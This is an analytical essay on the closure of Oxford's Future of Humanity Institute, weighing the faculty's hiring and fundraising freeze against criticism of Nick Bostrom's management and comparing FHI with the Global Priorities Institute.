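Bostrom thinks the faculty made FHI's work harder on purpose. Speaking to Ough, he described the rules that multiplied in 2019 and 2020 as "everything instituted to throw sand into the gears". Every former staff member Ough interviewed for his article believed the faculty intended the freezes to throttle FHI's work. Several said relations got worse in 2018, when Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty. Timpson declined to comment. But Open Philanthropy also made its award that year, and FHI took on its first research scholars. That much extra hiring would probably have strained relations under any chair.

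The fundraising freeze is the best evidence of hostility, because a shortage of administrators explains limits on hiring better than it explains turning down money. The philosopher Richard Chappell, commenting online on Sandberg's final report, called the freeze "extremely unusual" and wondered whether the university had hurt its own finances for the sake of academic politics. But the faculty may have had a more innocent reason, since FHI already had millions of pounds it could not spend, and each new grant would have meant more posts to fill and more promises to donors.

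Nobody has shown a motive for obstruction. One FHI alumnus, speaking to Ough, wondered whether the institute had become a target of jealousy. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism suspected a personal grudge against the wider movement. Ough reports no evidence for either explanation.

The faculty also did not act as if it wanted to close FHI quickly. It negotiated exceptions to the freeze, reviewed the institute in 2022, lent it an administrator and waited until late 2023 to end the remaining contracts. It may have wanted to force changes at FHI and then given up, or it may have been content to let the institute shrink, which is closer to how Bostrom saw it. Another commenter on Sandberg's report asked what problems at FHI could have prompted such an unusual step, and why nobody resolved them over the next two or three years. Only the faculty could fully answer this, and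 it has not published its reasons.

### Management at FHI

The sharpest criticism of Bostrom comes from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who arrived at FHI in 2011, worked there for four years as an administrator, and became the founding executive director of a similar centre at Cambridge. In the discussion of Sandberg's report, he wrote that "garden variety incompetence" on Bostrom's part in managing the relationship was probably the largest single cause of FHI's fate. (He took the phrase from the question he was answering. He later said he would have worded it differently in another context, but he stood by the claim.)

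His best evidence comes from his first year, when FHI staff regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted to do. Ó hÉigeartaigh got to know him and started meeting him once a month to go through FHI's plans. Nearly all of them turned out to be possible, though FHI sometimes had to follow a process it had been ignoring, or tell someone who needed to know. FHI's failure to do these things had been making a lot of extra work for the administrator. Afterwards he regularly worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines, and he once spent Easter Monday sorting out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

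Ó hÉigeartaigh also remembers Bostrom being stubborn about many small things, including fonts and expensive cups, and FHI treating ordinary requests as battles to win against the university. Some of the offences were trivial. According to Ough, the university rebuked staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, and the faculty had to pay the monthly charges.

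One participant in the discussion defended Bostrom, arguing that FHI had kept its intellectual independence for longer than any comparable institute and that this may have required some of its fights with the university. Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that independence was worth some conflict, but said that most of the administrative fights had little to do with it. He thought an institute with strange ideas should try to be easy to deal with in other ways. The participant who had defended Bostrom then spoke privately to more people from FHI and became more sympathetic to Ó hÉigeartaigh's view.

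An important limit of Ó hÉigeartaigh's testimony is that he left around 2015, when FHI was much smaller, before Open Philanthropy's grants and well before the freeze. He was still working with Oxford on possible solutions in 2022, but he expects that by FHI's later years the friction was too entrenched for a monthly meeting to fix. He also thinks the university behaved very badly at times, though not much worse than one should expect of an ancient institution with more than 10,000 employees. He compares the later years to a failing marriage in which each side saw everything the other did in the worst light.

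Carrick Flynn, the administrator who dealt with the 308 emails, put more of the blame on Oxford, writing in the same discussion that "FHI died because Oxford killed it." Flynn worked at FHI for three and a half years and compared managing the faculty to standing between two belt grinders. But he urged people to take Ó hÉigeartaigh's view seriously and credited him with helping to keep FHI alive. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Flynn's emails were about a grant that already had its approvals, so better manners from Bostrom would probably not have prevented many of them. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that FHI needed the faculty's goodwill for many other things and wasted it.

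Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter of August 2021 was written closer to the freeze. He praised Bostrom as an intellectual leader but wrote that he delegated badly, was reluctant to put effort into communicating with staff, and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. jtm, who saw what is almost certainly the same letter, quotes it as attributing FHI's inability to hire or raise money to an "unreasonably bad relationship with the faculty".

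Cotton-Barratt addressed the letter to Bostrom and shared it with FHI's staff and some of its allies. It later reached the faculty, to the dismay of people at FHI. Ough says that Cotton-Barratt did not pass it on, but does not say who did. Bostrom called the letter well-meaning but "a bit of a facepalm", the product of a culture of extreme openness among effective altruists, and said it "set us back administratively by about a year". The freeze was already months old, so the letter cannot have caused it. If Bostrom is right about the delay, though, it did real harm, because contracts kept running out in the meantime. Ough reports no denial of the letter's substance. In 2024 Cotton-Barratt said that Bostrom had done "a great job building FHI" and that he had written the letter in the hope of improving it.

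In his final report, Sandberg also concedes that FHI did not put enough into "university politics and sociality" to build a stable relationship with the faculty. He writes that its staff several times made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of the university because they misjudged how people would take a message. He thinks FHI also somewhat failed to replace its informal early structure as it grew. He gives no examples of the messages that went wrong, but his admission is more credible because he stayed for 18 years and plainly loved the place.

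Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who now criticizes FHI's research, was harsher. She told Ough that Bostrom was an autocratic leader who ignored signs of trouble, and that his stubbornness suited a philosopher better than the head of an institute in a political setting. These critics held different jobs and disagree about the value of FHI's work, so their agreement is good evidence that FHI handled the faculty badly, though weaker evidence that better handling would have prevented the freeze.

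### A bad fit

FHI and the faculty also wanted different things. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI had also outgrown the faculty, attracted more money and attention, and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers didn't think much of the institute.

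The gap was narrower at the start. Between November 2005 and July 2007, the still tiny institute produced 40 journal papers and 43 articles and book chapters, by Sandberg's count. Its staff felt they had to write things that other academics would recognise. As FHI became better known, it attracted funders who asked for less of this, and Ough thinks the gap grew as a result. If so, Open Philanthropy's support would have widened the gap by freeing FHI from the conventional work that had made it easier for the faculty to understand, while also paying for growth that needed the faculty's cooperation.

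People still argue about whether FHI's work was good for Oxford. In *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a forum thread from April 2024, one contributor sympathised with the university because some of FHI's late work, such as a proposal for a national biosecurity institute, looked to them more like activism than research. Another replied that social scientists regularly recommend policies, often more controversial ones. Cotton-Barratt suggested elsewhere that FHI had benefited from Oxford's prestige in its early years and would eventually add more to that prestige than it had gained. If so, much of the benefit to Oxford would come too late to impress the administrators who dealt with FHI.

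A bad fit explains why there was friction, and FHI's growth after 2017 helps explain why it became worse. It is harder to establish whether the faculty simply lacked the capacity to manage FHI, which Bostrom says was the reason the university gave for the closure. The grants may not have covered all of the faculty's costs of hosting FHI. In its April 2020 recruitment protocol, Oxford told departments to apply "extra scrutiny" to grants to make sure they did not add to the department's own costs, so it evidently thought that a post with outside funding could still cost its host money. But the protocol is about departments in general. Neither Oxford nor Open Philanthropy seems to have published the 2018 award's budget, which would show how much went to the faculty for administration, and the only specific bill anyone has described is for the SIM card.

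FHI's short contracts may have created work for the faculty even when they ended. Under an established Oxford policy, staff nearing the end of a fixed-term contract had priority for suitable vacancies. Under the 2020 protocol, departments were to consider these staff for administrative and support posts before advertising the posts. Because so many FHI contracts ended each year, the faculty would have had more of these cases than most philosophy departments, although probably few AI researchers wanted such jobs.

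FHI had plenty of money, including the 2021 grant for administration, and in principle it could have solved part of the problem by paying for extra administrators in the faculty. Neither Sandberg nor Ough says whether anyone proposed this. From April 2020, the protocol required a central panel to approve any new administrative post, even one paid for by a grant, but full outside funding was one of the grounds for approval, provided that existing staff could not absorb the work. Extra administrators would not have given senior philosophers more time for appointment panels or more interest in FHI's work, so the lack of capacity may have been partly a lack of willingness.

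### Reputation

FTX collapsed about two years after the freeze began, and Bostrom's 1996 email became public two months later, so neither can have caused the freeze. They could have affected the late-2023 decision to let the remaining contracts end, though Bostrom says the university told him the email played no part. By then the university had finished investigating him, and FHI had fewer supporters than a year earlier. A contributor to *FHI has shut down yesterday* who had been consulted for a review of FHI's position couldn't imagine that the email had helped the institute win allies in Oxford, but said relations were "already highly dysfunctional" before the controversy.

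FHI's ties to effective altruism are unlikely to be the main reason for the freeze, although some people in Oxford disliked the movement's uncompromising way of comparing good causes. The ties long predated the freeze. Ord was one of the movement's founders, but GPI employed MacAskill, whose connection with it was just as close, and GPI kept hiring.

### Oxford's Covid hiring controls

Some people have suggested that FHI's hiring freeze was nothing special. In an online exchange with jtm, someone who had worked at another university argued that all of Oxford had stopped hiring because of Covid, that such freezes are normal, and that a university short of money has to decide which departments matter most. jtm replied that FHI relied heavily on philanthropic money and that this freeze applied specifically to FHI.

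Oxford's rules support jtm on the main point, since the university-wide freeze exempted research posts with full outside funding. However, the university's protocol uses the term "external grants", while Oxford had called the 2018 award a donation. The protocol doesn't specify whether donations counted, but it treats fully endowed academic posts as externally funded, so it would be odd if a donation for research salaries did not qualify.

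Other parts of the university were using the exemption. The Nuffield Department of Primary Care Health Sciences' *Recruitment Process during COVID-19* (June 2020) sets out a separate procedure for posts with full outside funding and notes that some recruitment was still going ahead. FHI's freeze also began months after the university-wide one, and jtm was still describing it after leaving in 2023.

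The Covid rules could have made FHI's position worse in smaller ways. The most senior research and administrative posts needed central approval, regardless of who paid for them. Contractors also had to go through a panel, which may be one reason the university could not arrange FHI's Covid forecasting contracts in time that summer.

### The comparison with the Global Priorities Institute

GPI is the best available comparison because it shared FHI's faculty, some of its funders and, later, its building. It also studied existential risk, AI and the long-term future. GPI kept hiring during FHI's freeze, so the faculty could still process appointments and had not ruled out this kind of research.

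The participant who argued with jtm replied that GPI could hire only because an outside charity, the Forethought Foundation, helped it bypass the faculty. As far as jtm knew, most or all of GPI's staff were university employees. Outside money later became important to GPI, at least for running costs. Open Philanthropy recommended £2,065,000 for GPI's operations through Effective Ventures, apparently in February 2023, and then another £2,395,000 in two grants through Effective Ventures and the university. So GPI too could pay for things outside the faculty's account, though this does not show that its researchers were employed outside the university.

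GPI was easier to host. Open Philanthropy's 2021 grant to it was worth about £600,000 a year, compared with up to £4.5 million a year for FHI under the 2018 award, so the faculty would have had far fewer appointments to make. GPI's researchers published in journals that the faculty's philosophers read, such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*. Ough calls GPI "less zany" than FHI and easier for other academics to understand.

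GPI also had different leadership. Its founding director was the philosopher Hilary Greaves. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Eva Vivalt describes taking leave from the University of Toronto to succeed her. Vivalt is an economist, so the faculty could evidently accommodate a senior appointment from another discipline at least once, though Sandberg had called such appointments nearly impossible for FHI.

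These differences make it hard to say why the faculty treated the two institutes differently. GPI may have had better managers, or it may have asked for less and produced more of what philosophers value. The faculty may also have been hostile to Bostrom in particular. The comparison is good evidence against a freeze across the whole faculty, but it doesn't show how to divide the blame between Bostrom and the faculty.

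The comparison with the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) has also become less flattering to the faculty. GPI closed at the end of July 2025, about 15 months after FHI, though Ough's book, published that year, presents it as the institute that survived the faculty's bureaucracy. It had lasted seven years, compared with FHI's 19. GPI's *History of GPI* gives no reason for the closure. If the faculty closed GPI because it lacked capacity or no longer wanted such institutes, Bostrom's management would matter less in explaining what happened to FHI. If GPI's funders or senior researchers decided to move on, its closure would be little evidence about FHI.
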